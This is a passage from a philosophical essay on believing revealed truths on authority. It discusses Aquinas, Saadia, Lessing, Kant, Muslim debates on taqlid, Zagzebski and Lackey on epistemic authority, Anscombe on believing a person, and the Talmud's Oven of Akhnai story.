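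Believers can also work out what follows from a revealed truth instead of looking for the reasons behind it. Aquinas thinks people can reason from the articles of faith much as they reason from the principles of any other science. In the seventh century, for example, Christians argued over whether Christ had one will or two. The side that prevailed reasoned that a will belongs to a nature, and that Christ, being wholly God and wholly human, has both natures and therefore two wills. They understood the Incarnation no better than anyone else, but they had worked out one of its consequences. Their conclusion is only as secure as its premises, and the premise that a will belongs to a nature came from philosophy, not the Bible.

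### Saadia and the money

The Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon (882–942), who led one of the great rabbinic academies of Babylonia, wrote about a case where people can expect to work out by reason everything God has told them. Hegedus, in *Saadya [Saadiah]*, explains that Saadia shared a view common among Muslim theologians of his time, that scripture and reason lead to the same truths and scripture is the shorter way. In a passage that appears in Akadem's *Temps de révélation, temps de raison*, Saadia says, much as Aquinas later did, that God still sent prophets because reasoning takes time and many people would never finish it. He adds that until they did, they would have been without a religion.

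Saadia illustrates this with a calculation. A man who has 1,000 drachmas gives 20 each to five people, 16⅔ each to six, 14 2/7 each to seven, 12½ each to eight and 11 1/9 each to nine. He wants to tell them quickly how much is left, so he says it is 500 and weighs the remaining money to prove it. They then have to believe him. Afterwards they can work it out, each at his own speed: each of the five groups received 100 drachmas, which leaves 500 of the 1,000.

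The weighing stands for the miracles that, in Saadia's view, proved that the prophets spoke for God. It lets people check the answer without deriving it. In the simpler version in Jewish Beliefs' *Saadia Gaon* (2009), a man hears how many coins are in a pile and becomes more certain of the number by counting them. In the longer version, people are already certain after seeing the scales, and they learn from the arithmetic why 500 is left.

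Saadia Gaon, in *The Book of the Beliefs and Convictions*, describes the work that follows as slow refining. A person who starts with ten problems reduces them to nine, then eight, until only the truth he is looking for remains. If he stops halfway, he keeps as many doubts as he has stages left. For Saadia, anyone who wants certain knowledge without going through the stages is asking to be God's equal, because only God knows without a process. Saadia hopes readers who believe "on the basis of tradition" will come to believe through understanding.

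The money comparison suits the existence of one God, which Saadia thought reason could prove. It does not suit the Trinity, because nobody can work that doctrine out by reason, and Saadia thought Christians were mistaken about it. But according to Hegedus, he also argued that although people can prove that God created the world from nothing, no creature can conceive how. That is close to Anselm's position in the *Monologion*.

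### Lessing's arithmetic teacher

The German playwright and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing went further than Saadia. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), he compares revelation to education. A teacher gives a child only what the child could have developed from within, but gives it "quicker and more easily". Likewise, he says, God's revelations contain only what human reason would have reached in time, but God gave people the most important truths earlier.

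Lessing treats the Old Testament as a first schoolbook and the New Testament as a second. The Israelites learned that there was one God long before they could have proved it, and Christians learned in the same way that the soul is immortal. A schoolbook may leave out what children are not ready for, but it must not contain anything that would keep them from learning it later. Children who keep using a schoolbook after they outgrow it start to find things in it that are not there, and they become petty, superstitious and contemptuous of anything easy to understand. Lessing blames the rabbis for this, which is unfair to rabbis like Saadia, who wrote a long book of arguments so that his readers would not have to rely on tradition.

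Lessing compares a revealed truth to the answer that an arithmetic teacher announces in advance to guide the pupils' calculations. Suppose the teacher says that 37 × 48 is 1,776. One boy multiplies 37 by 8 to get 296, then 37 by 4 to get 148. He forgets that the 4 stands for 40 and adds the two figures to make 444. Because he knows the right answer, he sees at once that he has made a mistake and looks for it. The second figure should be 1,480, and 296 + 1,480 = 1,776.

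A teacher's answer is useful even to a pupil who still has to do the whole sum. But Lessing warns that pupils who were satisfied with the result "would never learn to calculate", and would defeat the teacher's purpose in giving it. He is right about arithmetic, because pupils will have other sums to do. His warning applies less clearly to a truth that people need only once. Someone who wants to know whether there is a life after death may have no use for the method once they have the answer.

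Lessing also thought a people could lose a truth they had not worked for. He supposes that the first man received the idea of one God ready-made. When people began to reason about it for themselves, he says, they divided the one God into many, and so polytheism began. There is no historical evidence for this story, but pupils do often forget results they have merely memorised.

### Whether one person can hand understanding to another

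Aquinas's empty student and Lessing's idle pupils both have the right answer without understanding why it is right. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes the same lack in moral beliefs. Her example is Eleanor, who likes eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is right. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she does not understand why.

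Eleanor's friend could add a reason, such as that animals suffer on farms. Eleanor would then know the reason, but Hills thinks she still might not understand. For Hills, a person understands why something is so when she can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. If Eleanor cannot say whether the argument applies to eggs, or to an animal that died in an accident, she has only learned a second statement. Being told something can give her a belief but not these abilities, just as hearing that jugglers watch the top of the arc would not teach her to juggle.

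Some philosophers object that people often gain understanding from a single sentence. A camper who cannot light a match understands why as soon as her friend says that the box fell in the stream. But she already knew about matches and water, and could have said what would happen to damp firelighters. Her friend supplied a missing fact to someone who already had the abilities that understanding requires. Hills can accept that testimony helps in this way, and that a good teacher's explanations help people develop abilities they lack.

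Believers are hardly ever in the camper's position with a mystery, because they have no general knowledge of how divine persons work that a new fact could fit into. By Hills's standard, the best evidence that Boso understands something is the case of the angels, where he applies the reasoning to a question he had not asked at the start. He can do this because Anselm led him through the argument and made him answer. But Hills is describing people who grasp the *right* reasons. Someone could reason just as skilfully with Gregory of Nyssa's hook and bait, and work out a great deal about what the devil would have done. If Anselm's explanation is wrong, Boso has only learned to use a theory well, and neither he nor Anselm can tell from within the theory whether it is right.

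### Whether everything becomes clear

Anselm expected some darkness to remain for as long as people live on earth. Aquinas agreed, but he still thought it worthwhile to try to understand. In his commentary on Boethius, he considers the objection that nobody travels towards a place he can never reach, and that God is infinitely far above human minds. He answers with a saying of Hilary, a fourth-century bishop, that a person who devoutly pursues the infinite makes progress by going on, although he never arrives. Similarly, a lifetime spent learning a language is not wasted if the learner never speaks it like a native.

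Lessing hoped that reason could do more with revealed truths. He says they were not truths of reason when God revealed them, but that they were revealed "in order to become such". He tries this out on the Trinity, arguing that God must have a perfect idea of himself, and that a perfect idea leaves nothing out. Since God exists necessarily, an idea of him that did not itself really exist would leave out his existence. A mirror image of a man is empty because it has only his surface, but an image that had everything he has would be a second man. So God's idea of himself is as real as he is, and Lessing thinks people could hardly have found a better popular name for it than an eternal Son.

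The argument has several faults. A complete idea of a fire includes the fact that fires are hot, but the idea does not have to be hot, so a complete idea of a necessary being may not have to exist. If it did, there would be two Gods, just as a man and his perfect copy would be two men. The second God would also have a perfect idea of itself, which would be a third, and so on without end. Lessing offers the argument as a suggestion and says that his language may be too poor for his ideas. But Aquinas expected this kind of result when people try to prove a mystery.

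Lessing is not entirely consistent either. After saying that revelation gives people nothing reason would not have reached, he suggests in section 77 that religion may lead them to truths that reason "would never have arrived" at by itself. The two claims may be compatible if people can recognize that an idea is right even when they would probably never have thought of it. Many pupils would never think to draw the extra line that shows why a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but once someone draws it, they can see the reason for themselves. If revelation is a hint of this kind, people need it at first but can do without it later.

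Lessing thinks that people who have worked out a truth for themselves no longer need the evidence that first helped them accept it. He says that Christ's miracles may have helped people to accept his teaching at the time, but that they no longer matter for recognising that it is true. Anselm could not have agreed, because he wanted people to treat even his own best arguments as opinions wherever a higher authority had not confirmed them.

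Anselm and Lessing would have a pupil act differently when his working disagrees with the answer he has been given. Suppose the teacher's book has a misprint and gives 37 × 48 as 1,767. A pupil who follows Anselm will assume the mistake is his, check his figures, and go on believing 1,767 however many times he gets 1,776. He would be right to do so if the book never had misprints. A pupil who follows Lessing will also check his figures, since Lessing warns clever pupils that what looks like a blunder in the schoolbook may be "something more". But if he keeps getting 1,776, he will eventually correct the book.

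## Does believing on authority lower a person?

A pupil who gets 1,776 every time he works a problem, and still believes his book's misprinted answer of 1,767, has stopped trusting a skill he has. Even if the book is nearly always right, this seems beneath him. Kant made a similar complaint about whole populations and their religion.

### Kant's charge

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from somebody else. He blames adults for this immaturity, and calls it self-imposed, when they have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. His example is a man who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, and who need not think as long as he can pay.

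Kant also blames the guardians who profit from this. He compares them to farmers who keep their animals stupid, strap them into a baby-walker, and then warn them that walking alone is dangerous. He thinks most people would learn to walk after a few falls, but that the first usually frightens them out of trying again.

Kant's example of the doctor is awkward, because a patient who takes her thyroid tablets without studying medicine is not a coward. She has a job and a family and cannot spend ten years learning what the doctor knows. Kant's definition seems to excuse both her and people who take the Trinity on trust, since nobody can work it out, however brave they are. But people can ask whether the pastor who teaches the doctrine deserves their trust, and Kant's charge applies to someone who could ask this and never bothers.

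Kant thought an officer on duty should obey orders, and a pastor should teach his congregation the creed of the church that employs him, even if he doubts parts of it. But he thought the pastor must also be free to publish his criticisms of the creed as a scholar. Kant objected to an assembly of clergy swearing to keep a creed unchanged for ever so that they could remain guardians of the people. He said such a contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it, because it would be "a crime against human nature" for one age to stop the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its mistakes.

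A church could answer that its creed records what God revealed, so later generations will find nothing in it to correct. But the people who wrote the creed may have misunderstood the revelation, and a church that forbids its members to question the wording has given up one way of finding out whether they did.

Kant also doubted that the mysteries were useful. In a passage of *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) quoted in First Things' *Practical Trinity*, he says that the doctrine of the Trinity, "taken literally", has no practical relevance, even for people who think they understand it. A pupil, he says, would accept ten persons in God as readily as three, because he has no idea what several persons in one God would be, and the number doesn't affect how he should live. Kant therefore allowed people to give a moral meaning to any passage of scripture that goes beyond reason. If he is right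 about the Trinity, a person who accepts it on authority gains only practice in obeying.

Kant's objection works best against someone who has only memorised the formula of the Trinity, since nobody becomes more honest by learning that God is three persons. Christians also learn that the Son became a man and died for them, and Berkeley had already pointed out that people love and thank God differently if they believe this.

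### Trust, free assent and force

In paragraph 154 of its Catechism, the Catholic Church compares faith with ordinary trust. It argues that people keep their dignity when they believe what others say about themselves and their intentions, or when they trust a promise, as a couple do when they marry. Submitting one's mind and will to God, it argues, is even less contrary to human dignity.

Believing a revealed mystery is much like believing what a person says about their own intentions. A man who wants to know whether a woman intends to stay with him has to take her word for it, and demanding proof may end the relationship. Christians think that the Trinity is likewise something God has told people about himself. If so, being unable to work it out is no more shameful than being unable to work out what someone else is thinking.

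But the man has met the woman. Most Christians heard about the Trinity from parents and priests, who had heard about it from other people. They are more like a man who learns from a friend of a friend that a woman he has never met wants to marry him. He could ask how the friend knows without insulting her.

Aquinas replies that a believer's mind goes on working. In his question on the act of faith, which New Advent publishes in English, he adopts Augustine's definition of believing as thinking with assent. By "thinking" he means an unfinished inquiry. A believer agrees firmly but does not see the truth clearly enough to finish the inquiry.

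For Aquinas, a believer assents because her will, moved by God's grace, chooses to. She could refuse, so her belief is a free act and can earn merit. He considers the objection that she has no choice if she has enough reason to believe, and believes frivolously if she does not. He answers that the authority of God's teaching, the miracles that confirm it and an inner prompting from God give her enough reason to believe without forcing her to agree. Ordinary trust is often like this. A woman may have good reason to expect her brother to repay a loan, but she has no proof, and she can still refuse to lend him the money.

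According to the Catholic Treasury Network, Aquinas held that believers earn more merit if they study the truths of faith, because study shows their interest in divine truth. So he would not have admired Kant's man with the pastor either, although he might have thought the man's faith was real.

If faith has to be free, nobody can produce it by force. The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) declares that people must hold to the truth by personal assent. It says that nobody may force a person to act against conscience, or stop them from following it in religious matters, and that no merely human power can command or forbid the inner acts in which religion mainly consists. It bases this on human dignity, since people have reason and free will and are therefore responsible for themselves.

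This departed from Aquinas's teaching. He agreed that nobody should force Jews or pagans to believe, because belief depends on the will. But he thought rulers could use even physical force against heretics and people who had left the Church, because accepting the faith was like taking a vow, which a man is free not to take but must keep once he has taken it.

A ban on force does not fully answer Kant, because nobody threatens the man in his essay. But the bishops also taught that such a man's dignity as a person obliges him to look for the truth about religion, by free inquiry and with the help of teaching and discussion, and that he must hold to the truth once he knows it. They expected him to find it in the Catholic Church.

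### Muslims who know no proofs

Muslim theologians asked a harsher question than Kant's: whether a person who believes in God only by *taqlid*, on the authority of others, has faith at all. Most of them accepted *taqlid* in practical matters. Al 'Alwani explains in *The Scope of Taqlid* that it is proper for particular legal rulings, so an ordinary Muslim may ask a scholar how to divide an inheritance. But he says scholars generally agree that it is forbidden for fundamental beliefs such as God's existence, because people have to settle these by their own knowledge and conviction.

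Scholars who agreed that it is wrong to believe in God by *taqlid* (on authority) could still disagree about whether someone who does so is a believer. A forbidden act can still achieve its purpose, as when a man without a licence drives home.

Muhammad ibn Yusuf al-Sanusi, a fifteenth-century theologian from Tlemcen, in what is now Algeria, took one of the strictest positions. According to *Taqlid in Muhammad b. Yusuf al-Sanūsī* (2025), he held that faith held on authority is invalid. He argued for this from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example, the consensus of scholars and reason, and said in every one of his books that most scholars agreed with him. A creed in the online Sacred Texts collection lists him and the twelfth-century judge Ibn al-Arabi among those who called a person with such faith an unbeliever, but adds that "the learned differ".

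The standard was lower in practice than it sounds. The same creed lists fifty articles about God and the prophets for a Muslim to know, but on the common view a "general" proof is enough. For example, a farmer who is asked how he knows that God exists might point to the created things around him. A theologian would go on to ask whether these things need a maker because they might never have existed or because they once did not exist. The farmer's proof counts even if he cannot answer that.

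Al-Sanusi also tried to help people meet the standard. His *Text of the Intermediate Creed* offers short statements meant to lead a person out of "much blind acceptance" and into correct reasoning. He begins with logic, teaching readers to sort claims into the necessary, the impossible and the admissible.

He could ask for proofs because he thought reason could supply them for the basic articles. Theologians of his school held that people can prove that God exists, and can know from miracles that the prophets are truthful. Believers could then accept on the prophets' word whatever reason cannot reach, such as what paradise is like. A Christian theologian could demand proofs of God's existence in the same way, but if he also demanded a proof of the Trinity, no one would count as a Christian.

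Al-Sanusi's opponents could point out that Muhammad accepted people as Muslims when they declared their belief, without examining them in theology. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) had already complained about scholars who called ordinary Muslims unbelievers for not knowing the proofs. He said these scholars narrowed God's mercy and kept paradise for a small clique of theologians. Many later scholars took the middle view that someone who believes on authority is still a believer, but sins if he is capable of reasoning and fails to do it. Kant similarly blames only people who have the understanding and do not use it.

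The strict view has another difficulty. Students memorized al-Sanusi's creeds for centuries, and a student who can recite a proof but cannot follow it has accepted both the proof and its conclusion on authority.

### Al-Ghazali's broken glass

Al-Ghazālī, in *Deliverance from Error* (1980 translation), describes how he lost his inherited belief. He had noticed that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religion. He also knew a saying of the Prophet that every child starts with a sound original nature, and that parents then make the child a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. In the version the Abigail Adams Institute provides for students, he says he wanted to find out what this original nature was and what beliefs people take from "the authority of parents and teachers".

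Al-Ghazali decided that he knew something for certain only if no doubt remained and no mistake was possible. For example, he knew that ten is more than three. If a man denied this and turned a stick into a snake to prove his point, al-Ghazali would wonder how the man had done it, but would not change his mind.

Hardly anything passed this test. A shadow looked still to him, but an hour later it had moved. Reason could correct his eyes, but he wondered whether something higher might correct reason, as waking up corrects a dream. He says he doubted everything for almost two months. No argument could cure him, because an argument needs principles and he doubted those too. He says he recovered when God cast a light into his heart.

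Al-Ghazali concluded that nobody who has left *taqlid*, or belief on authority, can go back to it, because a person believes this way only while he doesn't realise that he does. Once he realises it, his belief is like broken glass, which can't be patched together and has to be melted down and made again.

Many people have doubted their parents' religion and gone back to it, but al-Ghazali could reply that they no longer believe as they did when they were seven. A child goes to the family dentist because his mother takes him. At thirty he may still go to the same dentist, but now because he has thought about it and decided that the dentist is good. So al-Ghazali's claim rules out a return to unthinking trust but leaves room for trust that a person has thought about.

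In a late work, al-Ghazali advised scholars to keep ordinary people away from theological argument, which might raise doubts and give them nothing in return. This may be kind if the doubts are hard to settle. But it protects people's belief by keeping them from noticing where it came from, much as Kant's guardians keep people in the baby-walker.

### Trusting oneself and trusting others

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends thought-out trust in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says she wants to show that the teaching authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church can be justified even for people who value autonomy. She adds that Kant's work contains no defence of complete self-reliance.

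Zagzebski's argument begins with the trust people have in themselves. Nobody can show that their own eyes, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them. People trust these faculties anyway, and she thinks they are right to, because being rational means doing better what people do naturally.

Other people have the same sort of faculties as she does, so a person who trusts her own should, to be consistent, have some trust in theirs. Another person's belief therefore always gives her some reason to share it, though other reasons may defeat it. She will also discover that some people are better than she is at finding the truth about certain things. Suppose she judges, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to get a true belief by believing what such a person believes than by trying to work it out herself. Zagzebski says that she should then let that person's judgement replace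 her own reasons on the matter, instead of adding it to them, which philosophers call pre-emption. She may treat a religious community in the same way if she judges that its teachings will survive her own reflection better than anything she could work out alone.

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support the argument for pre-emption from track records. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. Humans choose green only about three-quarters of the time, as if they could guess when the red will come, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who usually follows a better judge but sometimes overrules him seems to make the same mistake.

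On this account, a person who defers keeps her dignity because she decides whom to trust, for her own reasons, and can stop trusting them. Zagzebski goes further and says that "authority is entailed by autonomy".

The step from trusting oneself to trusting others is doubtful. Baril, in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, imagines that someone will give you a cupcake if you trust yourself. That gives you no reason to trust Joe, even if his faculties are just like yours. Zagzebski thinks people should trust themselves partly because self-doubt puts their beliefs, feelings and actions in conflict, and doubts about Joe need not do this. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that people have to find out by observation who is reliable about what. She seems right, but Zagzebski could accept this and keep most of her conclusion, because observation does show that some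 people are better judges than others. Believers would then have to examine the credentials of the people who taught them their religion.

Lackey's objection is stronger. A woman raised among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as she can and conclude that the group's teachings survive her reflection, because she learned from the group nearly everything she uses to judge them. Zagzebski (2017) maintains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that people ultimately have no other test, because the mind cannot get outside itself. That may be true, but it means her test works worst in closed communities, where people need it most.

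Pre-emption also makes mistakes harder to notice. Lackey supposes that her pastor, whom she accepts as a moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she has to set aside everything she knows about women. Zagzebski anticipated this kind of worry. She says that if a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would trust your own belief that you shouldn't take them more than you trusted the doctor, and he would lose his authority over you. Lackey answers that this is weighing the evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to replace. Lackey seems right, because a person can tell that a claim is outrageous only by comparing it with other things she believes.

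The problem is worse for mysteries, since many people find them outrageous when they first hear them. If a believer may use the test of the 4,000 pills, she has to ask whether she is surer of the Church's authority or of the rule of identity, which the Trinity seems to break. If she may not use it, she has no protection against Lackey's pastor. Zagzebski lets Catholics reject a particular teaching that does not survive their reflection, but she warns that those who do this very often will have less reason to think that the Church knows better than they do.

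Lackey would treat an expert as an adviser, like an expert witness in a trial. Jurors listen to the witnesses from both sides, then decide for themselves. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, allows that a completely clueless person may sometimes do best to pre-empt, letting an authority's judgment replace their own reasons, but he points out that learners often have reasons their teachers have not considered. As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Józef Bocheński calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed him, perhaps wisely, but learned nothing about planning a flight. Jäger thinks a good authority helps people see how much their own reasons are worth, as a schoolteacher does with pupils' mistakes.

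Anselm did something like this for Boso. But Lackey also says that people who cannot tell which of two experts is right can still tell which one explains more clearly and listens better. The swindler in the peasant's village might easily do both better than the philosopher.

### Believing a person

Zagzebski counts satellite navigation systems as a simple kind of authority. A driver loses no dignity by following one, but it is odd to say that she believes it in the way she believes her husband. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe examined this difference in "What Is It to Believe Someone?" (1979).

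Anscombe noticed that a person can believe a statement because somebody made it and still not believe the speaker. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is open but tells a driver it is closed, to send her the long way round. She knows that he is lying and that he is always wrong about bridges, so she concludes that the bridge is closed. She believes what he said because he said it, but she does not believe *him*. For Anscombe, believing someone means trusting him for the truth, which is why it can be an insult not to be believed.

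*Telling As Inviting To Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in her presence. A speaker who merely asserts it gives her evidence, and she remains responsible for what she makes of it. A speaker who tells her invites her to trust him and takes on part of that responsibility. Kant's man doesn't want this from his pastor, whom he uses as he might use a thermometer. It is more respectable to believe a friend, because each owes the other something.

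Trust in a person can still be servile. The Virtue Blog's *Anscombe on Belief* describes Anscombe's distinction between a motive for believing something and a ground for believing it. A young academic may believe whatever a powerful mentor says. If someone asks him why, he can answer only that his mentor said it, and he does not mean that the mentor is likely to be right. He has a motive but no ground. This is probably the best description of the kind of deference that lowers a person, and it applies equally to a believer who accepts a doctrine to please a priest.

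Anscombe, a Catholic, observed that "faith" in the Christian tradition had meant believing God. Aquinas had distinguished believing God from believing that there is a God. A philosopher who proved that God exists would know that there is a God without taking God's word for anything.

But as Locke saw, a Christian who believes what God says still needs a reason other than God's word to think that God has spoken.

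### Being free to ask

Suppose a bus driver believes in the Trinity because her chapel teaches it. She joined freely and has thought about why she trusts the people who run it, but she has never studied theology. By the Second Vatican Council's standard, she has assented as a person should, though the bishops would want her to keep looking for the truth. Zagzebski would be satisfied that she had judged the source for herself. Lackey would want her to weigh any doubts about the doctrine against the chapel's word. Al-Sanusi would ask her for a proof that God exists, and might accept a short one. Kant would want to know why she had never studied. If the reason is that she works twelve-hour shifts, that isn't cowardice, but he might still wonder whether she had ever asked the minister a question.

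Now suppose the chapel shuns anyone who asks questions. Nobody forces her to believe anything, but she will lose most of her friends if she expresses a doubt. Her trust is worth less than it was, even if she reflects on it just as carefully, because anyone who might have given her a reason to doubt has left or learned to keep quiet. She has heard no complaints about the minister, but she would not have heard any even if he deserved them.

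## Who may interpret or question what was revealed?

People who accept the same revelation often disagree about its meaning, so they have to decide whose interpretation counts. A churchgoer who is free to ask what "person" means in the doctrine of the Trinity may get one answer from her minister and another from a book, though both present the doctrine as revealed by God.

### Asking the prophet

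Aquinas thought that asking a prophet what a revelation meant would not always work. In *The Mode of Prophetic Cognition*, another question of the *Summa Theologiae*, he compares a prophet's mind to a tool that falls short of its user. The Holy Spirit can move people to see, say or do something they do not understand. In John's Gospel, the high priest Caiaphas says that it is better for one man to die than for the whole nation to perish. He is worrying about the Romans, but according to John he has prophesied that Jesus will die for the people.

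Aquinas calls this a prophetic impulse rather than complete prophecy, because Caiaphas does not know that God is moving him. But Aquinas adds that even genuine prophets do not know everything the Spirit means by their words.

Aquinas also thinks that judging a vision matters more than having one. In Genesis, Pharaoh dreams that seven thin cows eat seven fat ones, and Joseph explains that seven years of famine will follow seven good years. Aquinas considers Joseph the prophet, rather than Pharaoh, because God gave Joseph the light to judge what the dream meant.

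The view that prophets may not understand their own words helps Christians who find Jesus in the Hebrew prophets, since it does not matter whether Isaiah had him in mind. But it also removes a useful check. People can reject a reading of an ordinary letter because the writer could not have meant it. That is no longer a good objection to a reading of prophecy, so it matters much more who may say what the Spirit meant.

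### The Oven of Akhnai

In the best-known Jewish story about interpretation, a voice from heaven gives the answer and the rabbis overrule it. The story comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic argument largely compiled by the seventh century, and Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* gives it in English. The rabbis are discussing an earthenware oven cut into segments, with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer says the oven cannot become ritually impure because it is not a complete vessel. The others say it can, because it still works as an oven. Eliezer gives every argument he can think of, and they accept none.

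Rabbi Eliezer then turns to miracles. If he is right about the law, he says, this carob tree will prove it. The tree moves a hundred cubits (about fifty metres), though some say four hundred. The others answer that a carob tree cannot prove a point of law. He makes a stream flow backwards, and they say the same about streams. When the walls of the study house begin to fall, Rabbi Joshua scolds the walls for interfering in an argument between scholars. They stop falling, out of respect for Joshua, but stay leaning, out of respect for Eliezer.

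Finally Eliezer appeals to heaven. A divine voice asks the rabbis why they disagree with him, when he is right about the law everywhere. Joshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that people should follow the majority, so the rabbis pay no attention to a heavenly voice. Later, Rabbi Nathan meets the prophet Elijah and asks what God did at that moment. Elijah says that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

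The rabbis then burn everything that Eliezer had declared pure, and they ban him. His beloved student Akiva offers to break the news, because a tactless messenger could cause the world's destruction. Akiva dresses in black, sits at a distance and says that Eliezer's colleagues seem to be keeping away from him. Eliezer tears his clothes, sits on the ground and weeps. A third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are damaged, and whatever Eliezer looks at burns.

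Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court that banned Eliezer, is at sea when a great wave threatens to drown him. He tells God that he imposed the ban to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel, not for his own honour, and the sea calms. But Eliezer's wife, Imma Shalom, is Gamaliel's sister, and she fears what will happen if her husband pours out his grief in prayer. She stops him every day until she makes a mistake about the date or, in another version, goes to give bread to a beggar. When she returns he is praying, and she tells him that he has killed her brother. A horn then sounds to announce Gamaliel's death. She explains that all the gates of heaven may be locked except the gates for people hurt by others' words.

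### What the story defends

On one reading, the story is about who has the right to interpret the law. According to COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, even God, "as it were", accepts the authority of the rabbis. Similarly, a member of parliament who helped to write a law cannot decide a court case by telling the judge what he had in mind. Once the law exists, the court has to apply it, and the Torah had told people how to settle their disagreements.

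But the verses the rabbis quote do not obviously say this. In Deuteronomy, "it is not in heaven" is part of an assurance that God's commandment is not too difficult or too far away to follow. The verse in Exodus warns people *not* to follow a majority into doing wrong, and the rabbis used only its last few words. They therefore established their right to interpret the Torah by interpreting it, much as a country's highest court does when it decides how far its own powers go. Someone who doubted the rabbis' authority would not have to accept this proof. The evidence that God approved is also odd, because it is a message from heaven, and the rabbis had just said that such messages do not count.

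The other reading starts from the second half of the story. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who says that God accepts majority rule but not as a justification for hurting people with words. On this view, the rabbis were entitled to outvote Eliezer but wrong to humiliate him.

The two readings are compatible, but the second explains more of the story, including Imma Shalom's remark about the gates. The first doesn't easily explain why God, after cheerfully admitting defeat, would let the crops fail and Gamaliel die. According to Sefaria's *Achnai's Oven and "It is not in the heavens!"*, the older Jerusalem Talmud tells the story very differently, so the storytellers probably shaped the details partly to fit what they wanted to teach.

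The rabbis were also deciding how people should treat an oven. A majority can decide that, just as a football association can decide what counts as offside. This does not mean a majority could decide whether the dead will rise, because voting cannot make that true or false.

### Laws without reasons

The rabbis could argue about the oven because they thought they understood what made a vessel impure. Other laws seemed to have no reason. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, rabbinic writers distinguished *mishpatim*, laws that would have been valid even if the Torah had never mentioned them, such as the ban on murder, from *hukkim*, which are God's decrees. The ban on wearing wool and linen together is one of the *hukkim*.

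The standard example is the red heifer in the book of Numbers. A priest burns an unblemished red cow, and people mix its ashes with water to purify anyone who has touched a corpse. The same ritual makes those who perform it impure. The Steinsaltz Center's *I Enacted a Statute* includes rabbinic passages in which King Solomon says that he solved everything except this, and God promises to reveal the reason to Moses but says that for others it will be a statute.

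In the same passages, a non-Jew tells Rabban Yohanan ben Zakkai, a first-century teacher, that the ritual looks like witchcraft. Yohanan asks what the man's people do for someone with an evil spirit. The man says they burn roots under the person and sprinkle water until the spirit flees. Yohanan tells him that impurity is a spirit too, and the water drives it away. After the man leaves, the students complain that their teacher has fobbed him off, and they ask what he would say to them. Yohanan swears that a corpse does not make anyone impure and the water does not purify anyone. He says God has issued a decree that they may not break.

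Furstenberg describes this as presumably the boldest rabbinic statement that impurity is not a real force. It is also honest, since Yohanan could have given his students the answer about spirits. The non-Jew hears only that answer and goes home believing something Yohanan does not.

Some rabbis went further and took the red heifer law's illogical character as a sign that it was divine, according to Posen Library's *Pesikta de-Rav Kahana*, which introduces a collection of sermons from the fifth to seventh centuries.

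In CCEL's *Chapter XXXI*, from the third part of the *Guide for the Perplexed*, Maimonides says that people who prefer laws without reasons have a disease in their soul. They think a useful law might have come from a clever human being, while a useless one must have come from God, because nobody else would have thought of it. Maimonides replies that this makes human beings more perfect than their Creator, since people act for a purpose and God would be giving orders that do nobody any good. He also quotes Deuteronomy, where other nations hear Israel's statutes and conclude that Israel is wise, which they would hardly do if the statutes were pointless.

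Maimonides' opponents have a better argument than the one he attacks. They feared that giving reasons for the commandments would spoil obedience, according to *The Nature and Purpose of Divine Law*, a chapter on him in a Cambridge collection. A man who gives up pork to lower his cholesterol is following medical advice, and he may start eating it again when the advice changes. This argument has some force, because a person shows trust most clearly by doing what she would not have done otherwise. But a wife who trusts her husband's request to stay away from the shed doesn't need to hope he has no reason for it, since she trusts him because she thinks he has one.

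Maimonides held that every commandment has a purpose, even if people do not know it. In CCEL's *Chapter XXVI*, he reports a rabbinic saying that God concealed the reasons so that people would not despise the laws, as Solomon despised three whose reasons the Torah states. One forbids a king to marry many wives because they might lead his heart astray. According to another rabbinic story, Solomon thought he could marry many wives and stay faithful to God, but the Bible says he was wrong. Someone who knows the reason for a rule can decide that he is an exception, but he can also see when the rule has stopped doing any good. People who do not know the reason have to ask someone who does.

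Maimonides limits his claim to the general purpose of each law. He thinks sacrifice in general is useful, but he says nobody can explain why one offering is a lamb and another a ram, or why there are seven lambs and not eight. If the number were eight, people would ask why it was not seven. He calls anyone who looks for a reason for such details "void of sense". This seems right, and people can sensibly read other unexplained instructions the same way. A doctor who prescribes a daily tablet at eight o'clock has a reason for making it daily, but perhaps none for choosing eight over nine.

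### Doing before hearing

In Exodus 24:7, Moses reads the covenant to the Israelites and they reply, *na'aseh v'nishma*, which means "we will do and we will hear". Because "do" comes before "hear", the rabbis took the people to be promising to keep God's commandments before hearing them. Ten Minutes of Talmud (2019) points out that this reading is difficult in context, because Moses has just read the covenant aloud. *Nishma* can also mean "we will obey", so the people may simply have promised to do as they were told.

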